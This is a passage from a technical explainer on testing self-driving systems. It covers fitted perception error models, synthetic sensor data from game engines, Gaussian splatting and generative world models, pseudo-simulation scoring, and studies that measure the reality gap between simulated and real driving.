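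These results show which errors the simulated vehicles tolerated at this junction. The researchers did not take the errors from a real perception module, so the results don't show how often such errors would cause a crash on the road. Estimating that rate requires a perception error model fitted to a real module's output.

### Fitting a perception error model

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such a model from public material. They replayed the sensor recordings from the 1,000 nuScenes scenes through the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They then matched the resulting object lists to the annotators' boxes, allowing a distance of up to 10 m. An object reported 8 m from its true position therefore counts as a detection, whereas Kaul and colleagues allowed only 2 m.

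The researchers then grouped the objects by the conditions that affect perception. They divided the ground around the vehicle into 30° sectors and rings 10 m deep, then split the objects in each cell by how much of each object was visible (up to 40%, 40 to 60%, 60 to 80%, or over 80%). A grid extending to 60 m has 288 groups (12 sectors × 6 rings × 4 visibility levels). Each group gets seven numbers, two for misses and five for position errors.

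The two numbers for misses describe a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The states are "missed" (0) and "detected" (1), and the probability of passing from state $k$ to state $l$ is

$$a_{kl} = \frac{w_{kl}}{w_{k0} + w_{k1}}$$

where $w_{kl}$ is the number of times that objects in the group made this change from one annotated frame to the next. Suppose the module missed objects in 200 cases and still missed them in the next frame in 150 of these. In another 800 cases it detected the object, and in 50 of these it missed it in the next frame. A miss then continues with probability 0.75 and begins with probability 0.06, and the overall miss rate is 20%.

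These probabilities depend on the length of the time step. The nuScenes annotations are half a second apart, so a miss that continues with probability 0.75 at each step lasts 2 s on average. If the tester used the same probability in a simulation with ten frames per second, the average miss would last only 0.4 s. The correct probability for a 0.1 s step is about 0.94.

The position error has two parts, the ratio of reported to true distance and the difference in angle. The model draws both from a normal distribution whose averages, spreads and correlation are set separately for each group. For an object 40 m away, a 5% distance error is 2 m, and a 1.5° angle error shifts the reported position about 1 m sideways. Some groups contain few objects, so the researchers pulled each estimate towards the average of the neighbouring groups, most strongly where data were scarce.

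At each step of a simulation, the model looks up each true object's group and samples whether the module detects the object, based on the previous step. If the object is detected, the model adds an error to its position. As the vehicle brakes or swerves, objects move into other groups, so their errors change.

### The same recall with short and long gaps

Suppose two detectors each miss a stopped car in 10% of frames. Detector A's misses are independent, so the probability that it misses ten frames in a row, starting at a given frame, is $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$. Detector B rarely begins to miss the car, but a miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. For detector B, the probability is

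$$0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.04$$

Both detectors have a recall of 0.90, but a gap of this length is almost 400 million times as likely with detector B.

In the first section's example, the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s from 50 m away. At ten frames per second, if the module misses the car in all of the first 23 frames, even emergency braking comes too late to prevent a crash. The probability of this is $10^{-23}$ for detector A and $0.1 \times 0.9^{22}$, or about 1%, for detector B.

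In an earlier paper, *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the miss rate and the length of gaps in detection using hand-made error models. They connected Apollo to the LGSVL driving simulator and had the ego vehicle follow another car to a red light. Collisions became less frequent as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the vehicle could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

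In a test with a jaywalking pedestrian, the module detected the pedestrian in every frame, but with a set probability it lost the track and treated the person as a new object. As that probability approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake, much like Uber's software in Tempe. Frequent, brief errors were dangerous when someone was about to enter the ego vehicle's lane, though they did little harm when the other car was already in it.

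The same experiments exposed a weakness in the planner. Apollo failed to respond safely to a pedestrian standing in the road even when the object list was correct, and position errors made no difference. Without runs that used perfect perception, a tester could easily have blamed the injected errors for such failures.

### Camera, lidar and both

For the 2023 study, Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three models to Apollo's output, one using only the front camera, one using only the lidar, and one using camera, lidar and radar together. They tested each model in three scenarios: a jaywalking pedestrian, a slower car ahead, and both at once. They ran each combination 500 times in the simulator, by then renamed SVL, and gave an approach to within 1 m the same severity as a collision.

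With the camera model, the ego vehicle came that close in 99.2% of runs with the pedestrian, 61.6% with the slower car and 59.0% with both. It never came that close with the lidar model or the combined model. Runs with both obstacles were safer than runs with the pedestrian alone because Apollo drove more slowly when there were two obstacles.

Ranking the set-ups by detection rate would have given a different order. Directly ahead of the vehicle, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than the other two set-ups' rates did. The camera also detected the jaywalker about as often as they did, but it estimated the jaywalker's position so inaccurately that Apollo did not predict the collision.

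In 2020, by contrast, position errors had hardly affected the jaywalking test. This may be because the hand-made errors averaged zero, while the fitted model can include a constant offset. The later study also used a newer version of Apollo. The camera result applies to Apollo's software with nuScenes' front camera, and the 10 m matching limit let very large position errors into the model, so the result is not evidence that cameras in general are unsafe.

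### Does the model cause the same driving as the real module?

An error model is valid if the vehicle behaves the same way with the model as with the real perception module. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that checking this for a model fitted to real data would take physical tests. The check is easier if the real detector also runs on simulated sensor data, because the tester can then compare the detector and the model in the same simulated car.

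Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, working at Five, the company behind the adversarial perception errors described earlier. They trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate a lidar detector in CARLA. The surrogate predicts whether the detector will find an object and where the detector will place it, from inputs that include the object's position, size, type and how much of it is hidden.

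In one test, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a parked car. With the real detector, the ego vehicle braked at full power 13.5 s into the run, and it did the same with the surrogate. With perfect perception, it needed 9% of its braking power. Adding random position and speed errors to the true objects, without any misses, raised this to 38%. The missed detections had caused the late, hard braking, so a model without them gave a far too favourable result.

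A second test used a different lidar detector, CenterPoint, on a varied set of urban and motorway routes:

| Measure | Real detector | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The surrogate reproduced the number of collisions well, but the vehicle completed more of the route with it than with the real detector. The real detector sometimes reported street furniture as an object, which disrupted the planner, and the surrogate cannot produce such phantom objects. In the parked-car test, a simulated frame took 0.09 s with the surrogate and 1.64 s with the real detector and simulated lidar, so a tester could run almost 20 times as many drives in the same time.

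*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used real sensor data and compared plans instead of drives. The researchers, at Uber's automated driving division, had recordings with both annotations and the output of a real perception and prediction system. They ran a planner on that output and on the output of five error models, then compared the plans and checked which would lead to a collision. The false-alarm figures below follow from the paper's two collision measures.

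| Error model | Real collisions it reproduced | Share of its collisions that were false alarms | Average distance from the real plan after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 58% | 15% | 9.5 cm |
| Simple random errors | 93% | 65% | 15.9 cm |
| Random errors with a fitted distribution | 94% | 74% | 18.0 cm |
| Errors that depend on the object | 64% | 14% | 7.0 cm |
| Errors that depend on the whole scene | 74% | 16% | 5.6 cm |

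Random errors gave a less realistic test than no errors, even when their overall distribution matched the data. They reproduced almost every real collision, but mainly because they caused so many collisions overall. The best model was a neural network that receives an overhead picture of the road, the objects and the areas hidden from view. It learns where the real system makes mistakes, and it can also report objects that aren't there. It still missed a quarter of the real collisions, and the comparison was open-loop, so small differences between plans could not accumulate.

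### Perception that is always right or always wrong

A tester can narrow the search for harmful errors before building any error model. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, simulate each situation twice, first with perception that is always right and then with perception that is always wrong. They set aside situations where the vehicle crashes both times, since better perception would not help, and those where it crashes neither time. They study the real perception software only in the remaining "region of uncertainty", where the vehicle is safe with correct perception but crashes with wrong perception.

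Their example is an emergency braking system in a vehicle that approaches a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measures the distance within 30 m. Farther out, the system relies on a neural network that decides whether a camera image contains a car. The network therefore matters only when the starting distance is above 30 m, and then only for certain combinations of speed and distance.

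The researchers then generated road pictures with a car at different positions and brightness levels, and looked for those in which the network failed to recognise the car. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss the car when the picture was dark and the car was in the middle of the road. At 25 mph and a distance of 40 m, such a miss led to a collision, but at the same speed and 45 m, the radar still detected the car in time. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away in one picture, but this made no difference because the radar covers that distance.

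The method saves the most effort when perception has one simple job, such as answering "car or no car". An object list can be wrong in so many ways that "always wrong" has no single meaning. Errors that come and go can also be worse than either extreme. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a pedestrian 40 m ahead will step into its lane in 3.5 s. If the module detects the pedestrian at once, the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s and stops within 24 m. If the module never detects the pedestrian, the vehicle drives past before the pedestrian steps out. But if the module misses the pedestrian for only the first 1.2 s, the vehicle brakes late and is crossing the pedestrian's path at 3 m/s when the pedestrian steps out. The two screening runs, with immediate detection and with no detection, both end safely, so the tester would set this situation aside.

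### Calculating the risk for a taxiing aircraft

If the system is simple enough, a tester can calculate the probability of failure without running simulations. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and in which direction it points. The researchers reduced these estimates to five positions and three headings, and ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. They counted how often it gave each answer for each true state, which produces a table called a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities, here for the heading:

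| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain of the whole system. The rest of the chain is the controller's rules and a simplified model of the aircraft's motion. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

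The first two steps can be worked out by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.27, the controller turns it right, usually because the network has estimated a left heading. It is now to the right of the line and pointing right. With probability 0.037, the network's estimate of this state is so wrong that the controller turns right again, and in this model the second turn exceeds the 35° limit. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

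The calculation assumes that each image is an independent sample. If a shadow on the taxiway caused the first wrong turn, the shadow would probably still be there in the second image. If the second wrong turn were as likely as the first, the probability would be 7%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network estimated the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% of all images. Adding the check lowered the calculated risk. If failures were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.6%, but a dirty lens could make every image fail.

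The table comes from a limited sample, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the risk. This was so slow that they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

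A team that retrains the network only has to replace the table, because the table is separate from the rest of the chain. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a related study of TaxiNet, also models the controller and the aircraft's movement separately from the network.

Control engineers have begun to use error models for cars similarly. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) represents perception as the true scene plus an error, which can be a random jump, measurement noise or a bias within known limits. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) argues that engineers usually assume ideal perception when they design driving policies, and that they should account for such errors.

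### How error models mislead

An error model can reproduce only the kinds of error that its designers included and its data contain. The models by Piazzoni and colleagues and by Five start from real objects, so neither can test whether the planner brakes for an object that isn't there. The data are also likely to lack rare errors. The 1,000 nuScenes scenes last less than six hours in total, so they probably don't include an error that occurs once in 100 hours of driving. Nascimento and colleagues describe an insect that landed on a car's rear camera and appeared in the software's all-round view as a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings. A tester who thinks of such an error can inject it by hand, but fitting a model to driving data would not have revealed it.

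Smoothing can hide gaps in the data. If a cell contains no objects, the 2023 model gives it the average of its neighbours, so the simulation runs normally even in conditions where nobody has measured the module's errors. Testers should record how many real observations support each cell and treat results from empty cells as guesses.

Wrong assumptions about independence can distort the result in either direction. In the 2023 model, the position error in one frame is independent of the error in the next. If a tracker calculates speed from successive positions, independent errors of about 1 m at ten frames per second cause speed errors of about 14 m/s. A real module that always places a car 1 m too far to the left would cause no speed error, so in this case the model makes the planner look worse than it is.

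Simulating errors separately for each object can understate how often the module misses several objects at once. If the module misses each of two pedestrians 10% of the time, independent errors would make it miss both 1% of the time. But if all the misses happen because spray on the sensor hides both pedestrians at once, it misses both 10% of the time.

*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) tested how the pattern of missed vehicles affects traffic lights that adapt to the vehicles automated cars detect. One model dropped vehicles at random, and another reproduced lasting gaps, such as those behind a lorry. The average number of detected vehicles was similar in both. The average delay was 46% longer with the realistic gaps than with the random ones in one run, but 21% shorter in another. The study concerns traffic control,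 and its results vary a lot between runs, but they show that matching the average miss rate is not enough to reproduce the effect of perception errors on the whole system.

An error model also goes out of date when the perception software changes. Suppose an update to detector B halves its miss rate to 5%, raising recall from 0.90 to 0.95, but a miss now continues into the next frame with probability 0.97. The probability of missing the stopped car for the first 23 frames then rises from 1% to 2.6%. A team using the old model would still calculate 1%, and if it corrected only the miss rate, it would calculate 0.5% and wrongly conclude that the update had made the vehicle safer.

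To refit the model, the team can run its existing recordings through the new software and count the errors again. It should hold some recordings back to check that the model's object lists resemble the module's in miss rate, length of gaps, and how often neighbouring objects disappear together. It can then use the model to search for rare sequences of errors that cause a crash.

The model describes only perception, so a planner update does not require refitting it unless the new planner takes the vehicle into situations that are rare in the recordings. For example, if the new planner follows lorries more closely, they will hide more of the road from the sensors, and the cells that matter most may have the least data.

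## Running the whole system on synthetic sensor data

An error model can't test an end-to-end system that has no object list. The tester can influence such a system only through its sensor data, so a closed-loop test needs a computer to generate new camera images as the vehicle moves.

Modular systems sometimes need to be tested as a whole on synthetic sensor data too. An error model covers only the conditions in the data used to build it, but the real detector will make its own mistakes if the synthetic image of, for example, low sun is good enough. Running all the software together also shows the effect of processing delays.

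*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, points out that failures are easier to trace in a modular system. A tester can replace the list of detected objects with the true one and see whether the failure disappears. With an end-to-end system, the tester may have to change the images, for instance by removing a shadow, and compare the driving. Only eight of the studies tested complete end-to-end systems, while 29 tested complete modular ones.

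The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in its real counterpart. A simulator that is easier than reality gives testers false confidence, because the system passes in simulation but fails on the road. A simulator can also raise false alarms by causing errors that would not occur in reality, and engineers then spend time investigating them.

### Game engines and sensor physics

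A game engine, such as the one behind CARLA, stores the scene as three-dimensional models with materials and lights. It can draw what a camera would see from any position, so the picture is equally good wherever the vehicle goes. The simulator's record of the scene is also perfect reference data.

Artists and engineers have to build these worlds by hand. According to Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, this limits the worlds' realism and variety. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues compared a real camera image with a comparable simulated one and marked differences in the overall look, vehicle models, road markings and road users.

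For lidar, the simulator sends virtual rays into the same scene and records the distance to the first surface each ray hits. The result is too clean, because a real sensor registers a point only if enough light comes back. A physical model therefore also estimates the strength of the returning pulse, which for a large surface is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\rho\,\cos\theta\;e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

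where $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the surface, $\theta$ the angle at which the beam strikes it, $R$ the distance, and $\alpha$ the rate at which the air absorbs and scatters the light. If the result is below the sensor's threshold, the simulator drops the point.

Suppose a car is 50 m away in thick fog, with $\alpha$ = 0.02 per metre. The fog reduces the returning pulse to $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its clear-air strength, making it as weak as a return from the same car at 136 m on a clear day. A simulator without the fog term would show the car plainly at 50 m, which could give false confidence.

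In the review, 28 studies model sensor physics, and half of these concern lidar. They cover effects such as weather, reflectivity and missing points, and researchers calibrate or check the models against real measurements. Radar is harder to simulate because its waves can bounce off a crash barrier or the road before they return. A model that follows only direct reflections leaves out the phantom objects that these indirect ones cause. A physical model contains only the effects that somebody thought to include. One study in the review calibrated a model of tyre spray, but a simulator without such a model will show no spray behind a lorry on a wet road.

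### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction starts from a real recording instead of a hand-built world. In one common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as a huge number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the images it renders from the original camera positions match the recording. It can then render the scene from new camera positions.

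The images get worse as the simulated vehicle moves away from the recorded path. For example, the recording vehicle may have driven past a parked van without capturing the pavement behind it. If the system under test swerves and gets a view behind the van, the reconstruction has no data for that area. The image may then contain holes or smears, and the system may react to those instead of the street.

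Waymo and the chip maker NVIDIA, which both develop generative simulators, describe this weakness. Both have an interest in pointing it out, but the way Cao and colleagues use reconstruction suggests that it is real. They render views no more than 2 m to either side of the human driver's position, leave out recordings with water drops or glare on the lens, and discard reconstructions that look poor. Each scene takes one to two hours of computing.

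Image quality was measured with LPIPS, which scores how different two pictures look, so lower is better. Correcting the estimated camera positions helped reduce the score from 0.322 to 0.253, and an earlier method scored 0.354. The test images came from the recorded path, between the frames used for reconstruction, so these scores are only weak evidence of quality two metres to the side of that path, where quality matters most to a tester.

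### Generating images as the vehicle drives

A generative simulator is a video model that has learned from many hours of driving how a scene usually continues. It produces new images in response to the vehicle's movement and doesn't need a three-dimensional model of how the scene looks. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains how one such simulator works in a closed loop.

A conventional simulator, AlpaSim, tracks the road, the ego vehicle and the other road users. When the driving system sends a command, AlpaSim moves the ego vehicle and draws a schematic of the new view, with coloured lines for lanes and shaded boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns this schematic into realistic camera images. It also uses a text description of the weather and time of day, a real first image, and a memory of its earlier frames, which keeps the scene consistent. The driving system receives the images and sends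 its next command.

NVIDIA trained the model on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. It produces 68 frames per second for one camera on a single high-end graphics processor, more than twice the frame rate of the training videos. It generates eight frames at a time for one camera and 16 for four cameras. At 30 frames per second, these batches last 0.27 s and 0.53 s, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 4 m and 8 m. If the system brakes just after a batch begins, the images cannot show the effect until the next batch, and in an emergency that delay could change the outcome.

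The video model may not draw the scene as the schematic specifies. If it leaves out a pedestrian whose box is in the schematic, the system may drive on and the simulator records a false alarm, a collision with a pedestrian missing from the images. If the model draws every pedestrian more clearly than a camera would at dusk, the system may pass a test that it would fail on the road. Testers can look for such errors by running an independent detector on the generated images and comparing its output with the boxes.

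NVIDIA writes that generative models can produce pedestrians who respond to an approaching vehicle, but in the set-up it describes, the paths of other road users are fixed in advance, for example from a recording. A tester who wants them to react has to add a traffic model that controls their movement.

Waymo (2026) announced its own generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and it produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the ego vehicle's movement, the road layout and other road users, or change the scene with a written instruction. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo vehicle would have recorded. One use is to replay a drive in which the vehicle gave way and test whether it could safely have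 gone first.

Because Genie 3 learned from more than driving data, Waymo can use it to simulate things that its fleet has never recorded, such as an elephant on the road. Nobody can check the simulated lidar data for these scenes against a real recording. Waymo also acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and it uses a more efficient version of the model for them. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

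One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a flooded cul-de-sac. Three months later, Waymo issued the flood recall described earlier, after a vehicle had detected deep water and driven on. A synthetic flood is useful only if the company tests how the vehicle responds to it, and if the vehicle responds the same way on a real road.

The British company Wayve has taken a similar approach. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a model that generates matching views of common and rare situations from several cameras. Its successor, GAIA-3, appeared in December 2025. Wayve designed it specifically to evaluate end-to-end systems, according to James (2025) in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*.

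### A compromise between open and closed loop

NAVSIM, the non-reactive benchmark from the first section, avoids producing sensor data during the test. Its first version scores only the four-second path that the system plans from real camera images. Like other open-loop tests, it cannot show whether the system would recover from its own mistakes.

Cao and colleagues added a second stage for this, and call the result pseudo-simulation. It is the basis of NAVSIM v2. Before testing any system, they used Gaussian splatting to render views around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. These views lie half a metre apart across the road and 5 m apart along it, within the range that the vehicle could reach by braking or accelerating. On average there are 12 per scene. The system plans a new path from each view, and views close to where its first path ended count for more. Its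 total score is

$$s = s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_2^i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the score for the first plan, $s_2^i$ the score for the plan from view $i$, and $d_i$ the distance between that view and the end of the first path. The researchers set $\sigma^2$ to 0.1.

Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.1 m from one view and 0.4 m from another, and the other views are too far away to matter. The two weights are 0.95 and 0.45, or 68% and 32% of their sum. If the system drives perfectly from the first view and leaves the road from the second, the second stage scores 0.68 and the total score is 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.61. The first version of NAVSIM would not have revealed this weakness.

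The method needs 13 plans per scene, including 12 in the second stage whose order of calculation doesn't matter. An eight-second closed-loop simulation with ten steps per second needs 80 plans, calculated one after another.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the scores predict closed-loop driving by comparing them with results from the nuPlan simulator for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89 for pseudo-simulation and 0.83 for the single-stage test. The corresponding values of $R^2$, the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that a straight line accounts for, were 0.8 and 0.7. An older measure, the distance from the human driver's path, had almost no correlation with closed-loop driving.

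The method used earlier for 16 detectors gives 95% intervals of 0.83 to 0.93 for pseudo-simulation and 0.75 to 0.89 for the single-stage test. The 83 planners are also variants of only five designs, so they provide less information than 83 independent planners would. An advantage for the second stage is plausible but not certain.

None of these planners used the images. nuPlan gave them the true positions of all objects and a detailed map. The correlation therefore supports testing from several positions, but it is not evidence that the rendered images are good enough.

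The researchers ran a separate test with Latent TransFuser, an end-to-end planner trained only on real images. As well as planning, it produces a map of the road, walkways and vehicles, which they compared with the annotations. The map score is the average intersection over union (IoU) in percent, and the planning score also has a maximum of 100.

| Images | Map score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
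| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, shifted positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

At the recorded position, rendering lowered the map score by 8.4 points but the planning score by only 1.3, so most of the new perception errors did not affect the plan. At the shifted positions, the map score stayed about the same while the planning score fell by 17 points. Cao and colleagues conclude that the planner performs poorly at unfamiliar positions, and that rendering artefacts are not the main cause of the drop.

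Another of their results supports this. PDM-Closed, a planner that receives true object positions and no images, stayed on the drivable area in 98.8% of first-stage scenes but only 90.6% of second-stage ones. Latent TransFuser had a similar drop, from 79.5% to 70.2%. So the shifted positions are harder even for a planner that image artefacts cannot affect. The synthetic images may still contribute to Latent TransFuser's drop, but this cannot be checked because no real images from the shifted positions exist for comparison.

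Pseudo-simulation has the weaknesses of its components. The other vehicles follow simple rules, and the test ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This exemption keeps annotation errors from counting against the system but can also hide a real fault. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts how a system will drive on real roads.

### Judging the data by the driving it causes

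Visual realism is the easiest property of synthetic data to measure but the least informative, because a network may ignore a difference that a person finds obvious or react to one that nobody can see. A better test is to run the perception software on real and synthetic versions of the same scene and compare its output. The comparison should cover individual errors as well as averages, since two runs can have equal recall but miss different objects. What matters most is whether the whole system drives the same way and gets the same verdict on synthetic data as on real data, and matching perception output is only a step towards that.

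*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) measured both the images and the driving. The researchers recorded a 450 m residential street in Munich, rebuilt it in CARLA, and used Gaussian splatting to produce more realistic images of it. The same end-to-end steering network then drove the real street and both simulated versions three times each, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

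| | Real street | Gaussian splatting | Plain CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Route completed | 100% | 100% | 20 to 23% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67% | not reported |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | not reported |
| Distance from real images (FID) | – | 38 | 246 |

FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean that they are more alike. Plain CARLA gave a false alarm, since the network could drive the real street without trouble. Gaussian splatting reduced the FID by 85% and gave the right verdict, but the vehicle was still outside the corridor two thirds of the time, by half a metre on average. That did no harm on this street, but an error of that size could cause a car to clip a cyclist. The network also steered more smoothly in this simulation than in reality, so a test there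 might have overstated its steering stability. The study covered only three runs on one street with no moving traffic, so it shows that better images can correct a verdict, but not how often they do.

### The right output for the wrong reason

A steering network can choose the same angle for a real image and its synthetic version for different reasons. It might follow the lane markings in the real image but a rendering artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. If the tester simulates worn lane markings, the network may still steer well because it is using the artefact, but it could fail on a real road with worn markings.

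Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for such cases. They had ten versions of an image generator each produce a synthetic counterpart to each of 96 real street images. Three networks processed every pair. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked the lane lines.

To find the evidence behind an output, a program searches for a small change to the image that shifts the output by a set amount. The pixels it has to change most are the ones the output depends on. Averaging these changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells gives an evidence map $M$ for each image. The distance between the real and the synthetic map is

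$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\bigl(M_{\text{real},p} - M_{\text{syn},p}\bigr)^2$$

and a large value means that the network relied on different parts of the two images.

The researchers first checked that this distance detects a known fault. They trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the steering angle, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network and could not be distinguished by their outputs. The first copy's evidence map was concentrated on the patch, at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and the first copy was about twice as far from the original network as the second.

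In 426 of the 2,880 combinations of image pair, generator and network in the main experiment, the synthetic image looked good by appearance and output, but the network relied on different evidence than it did for the real image. That is 14.8%, close to the 13.5% expected if the two properties were unrelated. The result shows that agreement in output barely predicts agreement in evidence, not that good-looking images are especially deceptive. The rank correlations between output agreement and evidence distance were also weak, at 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. Roadside features such as poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to matter less in the synthetic images than in the real ones.

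The study's generators were not very good. Even for the drivable area, the networks' outputs on real and synthetic images overlapped by only 45% on average, and three of the ten generators produced badly distorted pictures. "Looked good" therefore meant good compared with the rest, and a better simulator might give a different result. The evidence maps are also uncertain, because a second way of calculating them agreed well with the first for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11).

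Safaei and colleagues recommend using the distance to select scenes for closer inspection. A large distance is a reason to distrust a simulated result, but a small one does not show that the system is safe. The check takes only about one second per image and network, but it covers single images, not driving.

### The same obstacle course, real and simulated

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real driving. Their small remote-controlled car had a camera and a depth sensor, and it had to follow an indoor track and avoid obstacles. They tested two driving systems: an end-to-end network trained on real camera images, and a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor.

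Each system drove in up to four set-ups. In full simulation, both the car and its sensor data were simulated. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moved around the track but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the driving system received real sensor data into which a program had inserted virtual objects. The last set-up was entirely real. These are the numbers of failed runs, in which the car left the track or hit an obstacle:

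| Course and system | Real | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

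On the hard course, full simulation gave a false alarm for the end-to-end network and false confidence for the modular system. In the new room, it gave false confidence for the end-to-end network, probably because it left out the unfamiliar background that caused the network to fail in reality. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row. A tester who had used only the easy course would have concluded that all four set-ups were equally good.

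The table also helps to locate the cause. The end-to-end network failed the hard course when the images were simulated, even if the real car was moving, and succeeded when the images were mostly real. Its failures therefore came from the simulated images, not the simulated motion. When the researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, and the average difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The modular system's earlier failures in real runs had therefore come from perception, and the simulated depth sensor had been too good to reproduce them.

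Given the same commands as the real car, the simulated car travelled 30% too far and turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small. These motion errors mattered little here because the driving system kept correcting the car's course.

There were few runs. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as uneven as five failures against none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The chance is about 8% for four of eight against none of eight, and 10% for three against none. The false alarm is therefore well established, but each case of false confidence is less certain on its own. The car was also slow and drove indoors, so the results may not carry over to a full-size vehicle in traffic.

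Mixed reality also has limits. It needs a real car on a real track and runs in real time, so a team cannot complete thousands of drives overnight. The inserted objects are still synthetic, so a test of whether the system recognises an unusual object relies on the simulated part of the image.

### What researchers measure

Few studies make such paired comparisons. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 179 (76%) propose a way to reduce the reality gap, sometimes while also measuring it. Nearly all report some kind of evaluation, but only 61 use measures from more than one of four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Nine use at least three families, and three of those use all four.

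A study with measures from only one family cannot show how a flaw in the sensor data changes the system's behaviour and, through it, the test result. Even the 61 studies may not show this, because a study can report image quality and collision rates without linking them.

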